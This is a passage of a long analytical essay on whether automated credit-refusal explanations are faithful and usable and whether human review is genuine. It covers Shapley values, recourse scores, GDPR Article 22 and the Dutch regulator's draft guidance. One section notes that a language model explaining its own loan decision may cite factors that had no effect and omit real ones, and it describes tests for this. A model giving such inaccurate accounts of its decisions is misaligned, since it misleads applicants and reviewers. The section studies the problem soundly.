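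A letter with four reasons would have included utilisation. But a model with dozens of factors can have many interactions, and some may fall below the cut-off even in a longer letter.

The lender could instead rank each factor by its individual effect, which is how much the score would change if only that factor changed. History and utilisation would then get 4 each and rank first. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranking can also mislead. Suppose the model adds the 4 if *either* history is short or utilisation is high. Our applicant has both problems, so correcting just one leaves the full penalty in place. The individual effects of history and utilisation are therefore both zero, and a letter based on them would omit the applicant's largest penalty.

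Shapley values don't solve this problem, because they are the same in both situations:

| When the model adds 4 | Shapley value of each factor | Fall in log-odds if only utilisation is corrected | Fall if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if history is short and utilisation is high | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| If either history is short or utilisation is high | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An applicant or reviewer who knew only the exact Shapley values would not know whether correcting the card limit could change the decision. To find out, the reviewer would have to rerun the model with the correct figure.

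Shapley values still have an advantage, because they avoid counting a joint effect twice. In the original example, the individual effects add up to 13.5 when there is only 9.5 to explain. Shanklin and colleagues accept this as a reason to use Shapley values if a "principal reason" means a factor with a large share of responsibility for the score. They find nothing in the regulation that requires this reading, and the notice's purpose of helping applicants correct errors counts against it. We give more weight to that purpose when an applicant wants to contest a decision, because a letter that obscures the one decisive mistake doesn't help the applicant correct it, even if it divides responsibility for the score fairly.

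### From factors to codes

Once the software has ranked the factors, it has to turn them into statements from a fixed list, and this step can change the reasons.

A model often contains several versions of the same information, such as utilisation today, average utilisation over six months and the highest utilisation in the past year. The Wells Fargo procedure, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, groups related inputs into one factor that the lender can name in a letter. If those three inputs contribute 1.2 each, they all rank below inquiries at 2.5, but grouped as one factor in an additive model they contribute 3.6 and rank above it. In the example with the joint effect, a lender that grouped history and utilisation would give the pair the full 4 and rank it first. However, an applicant who read a reason broad enough to cover both, such as "credit profile", probably wouldn't know to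 check a card limit.

The list may also lack a suitable statement. Suppose a new model penalises applicants for where they shop, and the closest entry on an old list concerns income. The software might identify the factor correctly and still print a false reason. The withdrawn 2023 circular dealt with this problem, and the commentary still requires reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

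### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

An auditor can choose from many published tests of whether a lender's reasons are faithful. Most of them alter the applicant's data, run the model again and check whether the score responds as the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues prove that some of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Two of the tests apply to a list of reasons. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when the auditor removes the named factors. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the score remains when the auditor removes everything else. The two can conflict, as the original example shows, where history and utilisation matter only together. Here the auditor removes a factor by setting it to the reference value, and we use log-odds throughout for simplicity.

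| Reasons in the letter | Fall when the auditor removes them | Amount left when only they remain |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and missed payment | 7 | 3 |

The letter that cites utilisation does better on comprehensiveness, because removing utilisation eliminates the joint effect of 4 as well as the 3 for the missed payment. It does worse on sufficiency, because high utilisation adds nothing without a short history.

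Neither test is wrong. The comprehensiveness test counts a factor as a reason if the refusal depended on it, while the sufficiency test counts a factor if it would have supported a refusal on its own. People use the word "reason" both ways, and an adverse action notice doesn't specify which is meant.

A third test, *infidelity*, applies to the numbers behind the list. The auditor alters the inputs many times, uses the attributions to predict each change in the score, and takes the average of

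(predicted change − actual change)²

so that a lower result is better. If the auditor changes only utilisation, the score falls by 4. The individual effects predict this exactly, but the Shapley values predict 2, for a squared error of 4. If the auditor changes all four factors, the score falls by 9.5. Now the Shapley values are exactly right, while the individual effects predict 13.5, for a squared error of 16. Which set of numbers does better depends on the mix of changes that the auditor decides to try.

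Such changes can also create implausible applicants. A 23-year-old can't have a 20-year credit history, so an auditor who tests that combination may learn little about how the model treats real applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight tests of whether an explanation is faithful and find that the tests differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the word "faithful" leaves these choices open, so finding the most accurate test won't settle the disagreement. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of it. For adverse action notices, they think that purpose supports using a reference near the threshold but doesn't determine how to treat interactions.

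Shanklin and colleagues show that, for letters of a fixed length, the Wells Fargo procedure always selects the letter that scores highest on one particular correlation test. A lender that used this procedure and then validated it with that test would get a perfect result every time. Anyone relying on the lender's assurance that its reasons had passed the test would learn only that the software had done the calculation correctly, not whether it was the right calculation for an applicant with a misreported limit.

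### Choosing among true explanations

If several accurate letters are possible, the lender can choose which one to send. Barocas and colleagues warn that any explanation that discloses some factors and withholds others gives the decision maker this power. A well-meaning lender will use it to decide what is best for the applicant to know, but a less scrupulous one can use it for its own benefit.

A lender whose staff spend much of their time on disputes about card limits could start comparing applicants with the average of all applicants, which would remove utilisation from letters like our applicant's. A lender that sells debt consolidation loans might prefer a reference point that puts card balances at the top of the list of reasons. Neither lender would have to print a false statement, and each could name a test on which its reasons do well.

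Sebastian Bordt and three co-authors addressed this problem in their 2022 paper *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method for a model too complex to read directly. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper for the point that ambiguity in such explanations can let providers choose ones that are hard to contest.

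The rule that a lender may not leave out a principal reason offers limited protection, because the lender's own method largely determines which reasons are principal. Requiring lenders to fix their reference, grouping and scale in advance, and to justify them, would help. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that whoever evaluates an explanation report and justify such choices. An examiner could then test how much the lender's choice of reference matters by rerunning a sample of refusals with other references and seeing how often the reasons change.

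A lender can also avoid part of the problem by using an additive model, which has no interactions between variables. The remaining choices are then much easier for an outsider to check. Lenders may resist this, since many people in the industry see limits on complexity as an obstacle to better predictions.

### Reasons written by language models

Deployers can use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to turn reason codes into friendlier sentences, or to read the file, make the decision and explain it.

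The first use keeps the original reasons, and a deployer can check each sentence against its code, but small changes in wording can still remove useful information. If the language model turns "proportion of balances to credit limits is too high" into "you owe too much on your cards", the applicant can no longer tell that credit limits were involved.

When a language model makes the decision, its explanation is just more generated text. It may include factors that had no effect on the decision and omit ones that did. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), says in draft guidance from April 2026 that asking a language model to explain itself doesn't produce a valid explanation under the GDPR. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the AP reasons that such a model cannot evaluate its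 own parameters or training. Its example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This correctly explains the answer but not how the model arrived at it.

That example shows why a plausible explanation isn't enough, but not how often a language model's stated reasons for refusing a loan would be wrong. A deployer can investigate this for its own system. If the stated reason is four recent inquiries, the deployer can delete them from the file and run the model again several times, since its output may vary. If the model still refuses the loan, the inquiries weren't necessary for the refusal. The deployer can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's surname, and see whether the decision changes. Interactions complicate these checks, as they do the tests above, but the checks at least compare the stated reasons with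 the model's behaviour.

The American rules are an awkward fit for a general-purpose language model that refuses loans on its own. The CFPB treats credit systems that don't meet its criteria for statistically sound scoring as "judgmental", and such a model might well fall into that category. The reasons for a judgmental refusal must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed, but in this case no person would have made the decision. The lender would still have to give reasons that accurately describe the factors considered, and it would struggle to show that it had done so if it had only the model's own account.

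### The Dutch draft on opaque models

The AP's draft covers every kind of model that makes significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, and divides them into three groups. "Insightful" models, such as small decision trees and simple regressions, are easy to explain. The AP's example is a formula that prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. The second group consists of larger or more complex models that deployers can make transparent with additional techniques. The third group is opaque, and Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* gives large neural networks as an example.

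For models in the middle group, the AP discusses two kinds of technique, factor weighting and counterfactual explanations. Factor weighting includes SHAP, a widely used method built on Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the area around one case. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refused loans when the refused applicant and the reference are far apart, because a simple local model may not fit the whole distance between them. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. The AP cites a study that found none of the available techniques complete enough for a person to check the decision, so deployers may have to add information.

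The AP knows of no technique that seems sufficient for explaining the decisions of opaque models. It therefore wants organisations to determine whether they will be able to explain such a model's decisions before they deploy it. If they can't, it is hard to see how they could lawfully let the model decide alone. The AP's position is much stricter than the American approach, which lets a lender use any model as long as the lender can give accurate principal reasons for its decisions.

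The draft also requires more detail. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a person who asks for an explanation of a decision about them should receive the personal data used as factors, the weight of those factors, and intermediate results such as scores. Our applicant would then see the wrong utilisation figure and could compare it with a card statement, which would do more to expose the error than any improvement in how the lender ranks its reasons.

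Adding detail to an explanation doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex description of an algorithm is not in itself a concise and comprehensible explanation. The AP similarly objects to telling someone that they "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". It wants the lender to say instead that the amount requested had the greatest effect on the refusal.

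In a Finnish case described in the draft, a lender automatically refused a man a loan. When he asked why, he learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish, PPC Land reports. A fixed list of reason codes with no entry for sex or language could not have given him that information, however accurately the software ranked the other factors.

Deployers may limit an explanation to protect a genuine trade secret or to prevent a demonstrable risk of manipulation, but they may not withhold it altogether. They must also tell the person that the explanation is limited and why. Regulation B's notice rule has no comparable requirement, so a lender that lists only four reasons need not tell the applicant that a fifth came close. The AP took comments until 26 May 2026 and planned to publish the final guidance later in the year, according to the notice for its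 CPDP workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

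## Whether stated reasons help a person challenge or change the outcome

Our applicant's letter gives four reasons, all faithful to the model, but addressing one of them, recent inquiries, would not have been enough to secure the loan. The applicant scored 188 and needed 200. Recent inquiries earned 30 of a possible 40 points, so with no inquiries the applicant would have scored only 198. Income, which the letter omits, earned 40 of a possible 70 points, so a large enough raise would have secured the loan.

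The second premise of the usual argument is that affected people can use the reasons they receive. People seeking recourse need to know what to change before they apply again, while those contesting a refusal need grounds for saying that it was wrong.

### A score for useful reasons

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose choosing reasons by whether a change would help. Their *responsiveness score* is the share of feasible changes to one factor that would turn the refusal into an approval. The lender calculates it as follows:

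1. The lender sets out how the factor can change. Nobody can get younger, for example, and an extra year of account history also makes the applicant a year older.
2. The software generates every profile that the applicant could reach by changing that factor, including any knock-on effects. If there are too many, it takes a random sample.
3. The software runs the model on each profile and counts the approvals.

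For applicant x and factor j, let R_j(x) be the set of profiles from the second step. The score is

μ_j(x) = (approved profiles in R_j(x)) / (all profiles in R_j(x))

and it is zero if the factor can't change. In their small example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor.

| Factor | Feasible changes | Model's output after each change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
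| Existing loans, now 3 | 2, 1 or 0 | Approve, refuse, approve | 2/3 |
| Guarantor, now none | Add one | Approve | 1 |
| Age, now 24 | None | None | 0 |

If this applicant reads the reason "too many loans" and pays off one loan, the model approves the next application, but if the applicant pays off two, the model rejects the applicant again. Advice to find a guarantor would be safer.

One weakness of the score is that it counts every feasible change equally. If the lender treats any income up to a billion dollars as feasible, income will score close to 1 for anyone a big enough raise would help, however unlikely that raise is. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting changes by their difficulty, but the lender would then have to estimate how difficult each change is for each applicant.

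### How often reasons give recourse

Cheon and colleagues used three public credit datasets. On each, they trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted factors, and random forest and XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. For each person a model refused, they produced lists of up to four reasons using several methods, including SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The table shows the logistic regression results as shares of the people refused.

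| Dataset | One change is enough | Only several changes together are enough | No feasible change is enough | SHAP names no factor that would help alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% |

For 77.3% of refused applicants in the FICO data, SHAP identified no factor that would have led to approval if changed alone. This is only partly a failure of SHAP, because no single change would have helped 59.0% of the refused applicants. SHAP found a helpful factor for a little over half of the other 41.0%. It did much worse on the German data, where nearly three quarters of refused applicants were one change away from approval and SHAP never identified a factor that would have worked.

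A common fix is to drop factors that nobody can change, such as age, before choosing the reasons. On the FICO data, this only lowered the share of lists without a helpful factor from 77.3% to 70.3%. Most of the unhelpful reasons were factors that people can change in principle, but changing them wouldn't have changed the decision.

These figures may make the letters look worse than they are. A letter that names two factors could help someone who needs to change both, but the study counts it as a failure because neither change works alone. In another respect the figures are optimistic, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, and many real applicants can't find a guarantor or a better-paid job. The researchers also trained their own models on public data and simulated what applicants might do instead of studying real people, so the percentages don't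 describe any lender's customers.

The share of refused applicants with no way to change the outcome also depends on the choice of model. It ranged from 0.2% for a random forest on the Give Me Some Credit data to 53.1% for XGBoost on the FICO data.

Some advice would even have pointed people in the wrong direction. In a separate test with XGBoost on a more detailed version of the Give Me Some Credit data, monthly income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's explanations. In 10.7% of cases, the applicant could have gained approval only by earning less. One applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 would have had to earn at least $581 less. Another, using 99% of their available credit, would have passed at 66% but not at 55%. Barocas and colleagues had earlier used advice to earn less as a hypothetical, and thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn such a pattern or that anyone would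 let it. They may be right about real lenders, who can require a model's estimate to move in one direction as income rises. The XGBoost model in this test had no such constraint.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) applies a similar test to explanations that language models write when a computer system denies someone access. A judge model rates separately whether the stated reasons are true and whether the system would allow the request if the person changed exactly the facts named.

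### Applicants who cannot change the outcome

Cheon and colleagues suggest that when an applicant can do nothing to change a decision, the lender could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators instead. This makes sense for recourse, because it keeps the applicant from wasting effort on changes that don't matter, but it would be a bad rule for contestation.

In an invented dataset, the most accurate model approves people under 60 who have at least $60,000 in savings and refuses everyone else. A 65-year-old cannot change the outcome by saving more, but could still challenge a refusal that depends on age. That challenge is the person's only option, and a lender that left out the reason would take it away.

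American lenders couldn't adopt the proposal as it stands, because Regulation B requires them to disclose the principal reasons even if the applicant can't act on them. They could give the required reasons followed by a list of useful changes, clearly labelled as advice.

### From a reason to a plan

Even a helpful stated reason doesn't give the applicant a plan. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. The paper proposes that lenders recommend actions instead, and work out what else each action would change.

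Suppose the lender advises our applicant to earn more. The quickest way may be to change employers, but the applicant's time in the current job earned 55 points, the largest contribution to the score. A new job could add 15 points for income and remove 30 for time in the job. The refusal letter lists only weaknesses, so the applicant has no way of knowing that time in the current job was helping. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation can mislead in this way when it omits what a person must *not* change.

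The lender may also replace its model while the applicant is following the lender's advice. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal by Sandra Wachter and co-authors to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated change would get the loan even if the model has since changed.

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested how people use different explanations. Participants recruited online played career counsellors for fictional students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had ratings in four skills. Participants read the employer's explanation and chose up to four courses for the student to take over three semesters before reapplying. They earned a small bonus if the new application succeeded, and more if the student was ready sooner.

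The three experiments had 100, 100 and 102 participants, and each compared reason codes with a different alternative. The reason codes ranked the three most important skills, while a counterfactual gave a set of ratings that would have succeeded. In some tasks, the courses suggested by the explanation took three semesters, although another combination would have worked in two. The software that produced the explanation had no information about the timetable, just as a lender may have none about an applicant's childcare. In the last two columns, the best possible result is 2 semesters and the worst is 3.

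| Alternative to reason codes | Accepted with reason codes | Accepted with the alternative | Semesters with reason codes, when the timetable conflicted | Semesters with the alternative, when the timetable conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 77.2% | 78.5% | 2.47 | 2.90 |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 79.2% | 81.0% | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Two counterfactuals | 72.3% | 88.1% | 2.36 | 2.95 |

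The differences in acceptance in the first two experiments were not statistically significant. Participants tended to follow a counterfactual closely even when it led to a slow plan, while a ranking left them freer to work around the timetable. About three quarters of participants still preferred the alternative to reason codes in every experiment, so preference is a poor guide to which explanation helps people most.

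This is encouraging for reason codes, but the task favored them more than lending would. Improving any of the four skills always raised the applicant's score, so no reason could suggest a change that would lower it. The codes also ranked the skills for participants, who did not have to decide whether the original rejection was fair.

People may also respond to advice in ways its designers don't expect. Designers usually look for the smallest change that would work. In the experiments reported in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), participants were most likely to say they would act on a plan when it required the smallest possible change, but among plans that required larger changes, size made no difference.

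### Three people with grounds for a challenge

Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations would help people in three different situations to contest a decision.

Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that used a personality test to screen applicants. A lawsuit argued that the test excluded people because of mental health conditions and was irrelevant to the work. Behm needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview. Otherwise, he could hardly claim that the test had cost him the job. He also had to show that his condition explained the score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second of these claims. Another applicant with the same score and explanation might have no such reports, and so a much weaker case.

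Yaojun, an invented patient, is vegan, and a hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. Linking a vegan diet to fatigue is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and low iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation can help him argue that the model is wrong about him, but only if he knows how diet, iron and thalassemia are connected.

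Aisha, also invented, has a debt-to-income ratio of 35%, but a bank records it as 52%, perhaps because of a clerical error, old data or the wrong formula. The bank refuses her a mortgage because it requires a ratio below 43%. If it tells her about that limit, she can calculate her own ratio and see that something is wrong. But it may also be true that the bank would have approved a smaller mortgage. If it tells her only that, she'll probably look for a cheaper house instead of checking her ratio.

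All three also need information about the system that doesn't come from the model. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people deciding whether and how to contest a decision need to know what the system is for and how the organisation uses it, as well as how the model weighs its inputs. Behm could hardly argue that the test was irrelevant to the job without knowing what the employer thought it measured.

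### Why good advice is often poor evidence

A refusal usually has many true counterfactual explanations. Behm might have got an interview with a higher test score, more work experience, or some of each. A lender that wants to give useful advice will look for something the applicant can easily change. Huang and Grote point out that this search tends to exclude what a challenger needs, because forbidden factors such as race, sex and age are mostly hard to change. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to serve both as advice and as grounds for a challenge.

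Their argument works best for discrimination. In the other two cases, the same sentence could be either advice or evidence. "You would have been approved with a ratio below 43%" is advice for someone whose ratio really is 52%, but for Aisha it is evidence of an error. Yaojun could take his explanation as advice and start eating meat, which might harm him because patients with thalassemia need to avoid too much iron. In both cases, whether the explanation is advice or evidence depends on a fact that the affected person knows and the model lacks.

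Checking for discrimination can also require many explanations. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if only their race or only their sex were different, but would accept them if both were. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. If each of n characteristics has one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 3 for two characteristics and 63 for six.

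The deployer could run these tests itself but may prefer not to know the results. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Real loan officers might behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to leave the choice of explanation entirely to the lender.

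### Showing people their data

For data errors, Huang and Grote recommend skipping the explanation and asking people to confirm that their records are correct and up to date. Aisha doesn't need to know how the model used her ratio of 52% to check whether it is correct, and the applicant would easily spot the error in a card limit of $2,000.

The main advantage of showing people their record is that errors can occur anywhere in a file, while a letter lists at most a handful of factors. An error that badly damages the score is more likely than most to be among the listed reasons, as the wrong card limit was, but even then the letter doesn't give the figure. Showing the record also avoids disputes about faithfulness, because it doesn't require choosing an explanation method.

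Huang and Grote go too far when they say that confirmation guarantees that any error will be identified. People skim long forms, some won't remember when they opened their first account, and a person who spots an error in their own favour may keep quiet. If the bank showed Aisha only the raw inputs, she also couldn't spot a wrong formula, so it should show her debts, her income and the ratio it calculated from them. Huang and Grote argue for their recommendation but don't test it. The argument is strong, though, since the affected person often knows the true value and the deployer doesn't.

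The best time to ask the applicant is before the decision. Our applicant could have corrected the limit on the application form in a minute and would not have needed an appeal.

Data access does much less for Behm and Yaojun. Behm's test score was presumably correct, and Yaojun really is vegan.

### Repeated queries

For cases like these, Huang and Grote propose letting affected people put their own questions to the model. Behm could enter a higher test score and see whether the result changes, then try a different race. He would no longer depend on the employer to pick the explanation that helps him, and he could keep facts private by not entering them. If the lender or employer had to tailor the explanation to each person, it would first have to collect much more information about their lives. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because the explanation is supposed to protect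 people's autonomy.

With a single query, our applicant could enter the correct utilisation of 30% and see whether the application would have passed, which the card statement can't prove.

One of deployers' objections is that people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Suppose a lender's model has a single cut-off for utilisation and anyone can test any value. By halving the range each time, a person could find the cut-off to the nearest percentage point in about seven queries. A group of applicants who pooled their answers could map much of the model. Methods for protecting privacy exist, but Huang and Grote note that these methods require a limit on the number of queries, and each query a person loses makes them less likely to find what they need.

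Another objection is that applicants could game the criteria. Someone who knows the cut-off could borrow from a relative to pay down a credit card for a week, apply, and then run the balance up again. Huang and Grote add that people who are already privileged are better placed to do this, so more openness could increase inequality.

The gaming objection is much stronger against recourse than against contestation. An applicant who challenges an old refusal can't go back and change the facts. After a refusal, a deployer could limit queries to documented corrections and to characteristics that it shouldn't be using, such as race. Those queries would answer Aisha's question and some of Behm's while giving little help to anyone who wants to game the next application. The limit wouldn't remove the risk to trade secrets, and it would exclude questions like Yaojun's, which concern an accurate and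 permissible factor.

It is doubtful whether ordinary people would use such a tool well. In a laboratory study by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, 64 non-experts studied counterfactual explanations of a simple yes-or-no model. One group controlled how the software generated the explanations by weighting or excluding factors. The software varied these settings at random for a second group and kept them fixed for a third. The groups didn't differ on an objective test of how well they understood the model, but the group with control reported the most mental effort and frustration. All three groups could generate new explanations as often as they liked, so the study didn't test whether repeated queries are better than a single explanation. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Clara Bove and co-authors in which people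 who explored several counterfactuals about a loan understood more than those who explored one.

### Case workers

A person with ten queries still has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this person to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows everything about their own habits but not which ones matter. A doctor can ask the patient the right questions, and Huang and Grote suggest, following Vredenburgh, that a case worker could do the same for people affected by a decision.

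A case worker might have told Behm that his diagnosis could affect the test, or told Yaojun that his thalassemia was relevant to a prediction of fatigue based on his diet. A case worker who handled 40 rejections from the same employer might also notice a pattern that no applicant could see alone.

Providing a case worker is the most promising remedy for complex cases, but it is the most expensive. Independence would also be a problem, because a case worker employed by the bank has expertise and access to the model but works for the other side of the dispute, while an outside adviser may have neither the expertise nor the access. A sensible deployer or regulator would reserve case workers for high-stakes decisions and disputes that correcting a record can't settle.

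### Experiments on explanations and appeals

Researchers often assume that explanations help people appeal. Yurrita et al. (2023), for example, write that people need solid arguments to contest a decision meaningfully, and that these arguments require explanations. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) made a similar point. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." But participants also said that an explanation might show them there was no reason to appeal.

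A good explanation should lead more people with wrong decisions to appeal and fewer people with correct ones, so the total number of appeals might stay the same even if the explanation works well. A bad explanation could also reduce appeals by making a wrong refusal sound reasonable.

There is little direct evidence on whether stated reasons help people contest decisions. Upadhyay and colleagues measured success in reapplying, and told participants to improve the students' applications rather than dispute the rejections. Kölmel and colleagues measured understanding and satisfaction, and the participants had no decision about themselves to contest. Many other experiments test whether explanations make decisions seem fairer, with mixed results. Perceived fairness is also a poor measure of whether explanations help people contest decisions, because someone who wrongly feels fairly treated is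 less likely to appeal.

A better experiment would give people decisions about themselves, or at least about files they know well, and make some of the decisions wrong. Some participants would get reason codes, some a counterfactual, and some their recorded data. The researchers would compare how often each group challenged the wrong decisions and the correct ones. Reviewers who didn't know which group each person was in would judge the arguments. If the wrong decisions came from data errors, the group that saw its records would probably do best. For errors like those in Behm's and Yaojun's cases, it is hard to predict whether any of the three would help much without a case worker.

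## When a human review counts as a real one

Two weeks after our loan applicant sends in the card statement, the lender's appeals desk writes back that an employee has reviewed the application and confirmed the refusal. The applicant can't tell from the letter whether the employee compared the statement with the credit report or just clicked a button. The third premise of the usual argument is that a reviewer has the power to change the outcome, but that power doesn't help the applicant if the reviewer never opens the statement.

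For a review to be genuine, the reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome, access to the underlying evidence, an understanding of the system's limits, and enough time. The reviewer must also be independent of the first decision and must not default to the system's output. The main legal tests cover only some of these conditions, and they differ in what a deployer gains by passing them.

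### Removing one condition at a time

A reviewer who meets all six opens the card statement, sees that the credit report has the wrong limit, reruns the application with the correct one, and approves the loan if the score reaches 200.

A reviewer may do the same work and lack only the authority to change the decision. The reviewer concludes that the lender should approve the loan and sends a note to the credit department, which alone can change the decision. Nobody there acts on the note, and the refusal stands. Authority can also be partial. A reviewer who needs a manager's signature to override a decision, but not to confirm one, has less power in practice than on paper.

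A reviewer with full authority might instead see only the score of 188 and the four reason codes on screen. Without access to the applicant's attachment, the reviewer can't take the true limit into account. Adding the credit report wouldn't help, because it contains the error.

The card limit is a poor test of whether a reviewer understands the system, since anyone can compare two numbers. In a better test, a hypothetical health insurer uses software to predict how many days of nursing care a patient will need after a hip fracture. A doctor reviews the prediction with the full medical record, plenty of time and the power to extend the care. The patient also has dementia, which slows rehabilitation. The doctor notices this but assumes that the software's estimate of 16 days already allows for it. In fact, the developers left dementia out of the model, and a doctor who knew that would have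 added days.

A review is not independent if the underwriter who signed off the refusal also decides the appeal. This may do little harm when the applicant sends a new statement showing that the credit report had the wrong card limit, because the underwriter can blame the report. It matters more when the applicant argues that the underwriter misjudged the file, because granting the appeal then means admitting a mistake. A different employee may not be independent either if the head of the department that made the decision sets that employee's bonus.

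The time a reviewer needs depends on the case. A reviewer who has to decide 120 appeals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. Four minutes may be enough to check a card limit, but nobody can read a 60-page medical record in that time.

The last condition, that the reviewer doesn't treat the automated decision as the default, is the hardest to observe. A reviewer may meet every other condition and spend 40 minutes on the file, yet assume the refusal is correct unless the applicant proves otherwise. Sometimes the deployer encourages this, for instance with a form that requires a written justification for each override but not for a confirmation. The reviewer can still use the score, because a well-tested score is evidence about whether someone will repay, and a reviewer who ignored it might well decide worse. But the reviewer needs a reason to rely on it in this case beyond its appearing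 on the screen.

A reviewer can meet all six conditions and still reach the wrong decision. Meeting them shows only that the reviewer tried to find the mistake and could have found it.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Deployers must provide safeguards even when an exception applies. In two of the three exceptions, the person must be able to contest the decision with a human being, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

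Human review therefore matters at two points under Article 22. A decision can fall outside the article if a human takes part before it is made, because it is then no longer solely automated. For decisions the article still covers, having a human reconsider them afterwards is one of the safeguards.

This gives a lender a reason to employ an underwriter who does very little. If the underwriter's click counted as human involvement, the lender could avoid both the prohibition and the safeguards. European regulators ruled out the crudest form of this in joint guidance on the GDPR, which rejects token gestures and requires a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, proposed guidance that would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use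 it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

If our underwriter reads every file carefully, understands the model and often disagrees with it, a refusal is not solely automated, so the applicant loses the right under Article 22 to contest it. Yet a careful review before the decision can't replace an appeal, because the card statement arrives only afterwards. The consumer credit directive fills this gap for EU borrowers by giving them a right to a review whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing. Someone turned down in the same way by an employer or insurer may have no such right.

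### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a person whom a bank had refused a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would deny having made a decision and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had produced the score.

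The six conditions concern what the reviewer does, while the SCHUFA ruling tests human involvement by how far the outcome follows the score. That is easier to check, because a court can compare scores with decisions without working out what anyone was thinking. The case involved an outside agency's score, but the reasoning also seems to apply to a lender's own. If the underwriter confirms 990 out of every 1,000 recommended refusals, the lender will struggle to argue that the score played a modest part.

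High agreement doesn't prove that a review was superficial. If software is right about 97% of cases, an ideal reviewer will agree with it in 97% of them. So a regulator that relies on agreement rates can fail a careful reviewer who works with good software. Checking procedure has the opposite problem, because a careless reviewer can still take the training and complete the required steps. A regulator would do better to use both tests. Frequent agreement is a good reason to look at what reviewers open and how long they spend on it, and the regulator should base its judgment on those facts.

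Authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Austrian regulator found that indicators used in automated credit scoring breached the article. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22, turning the individual right into a list of conditions under which deployers may automate decisions. It would also let a deployer decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. At present, an applicant can argue that full automation wasn't necessary for a loan contract because an employee could have assessed the application. The new wording would defeat that argument. The proposal hasn't changed the article so far. In August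 2026, PPC Land described the legal text as still in flux, and Mills & Reeve set out the existing version as current law in November.

### The AI Act's design duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

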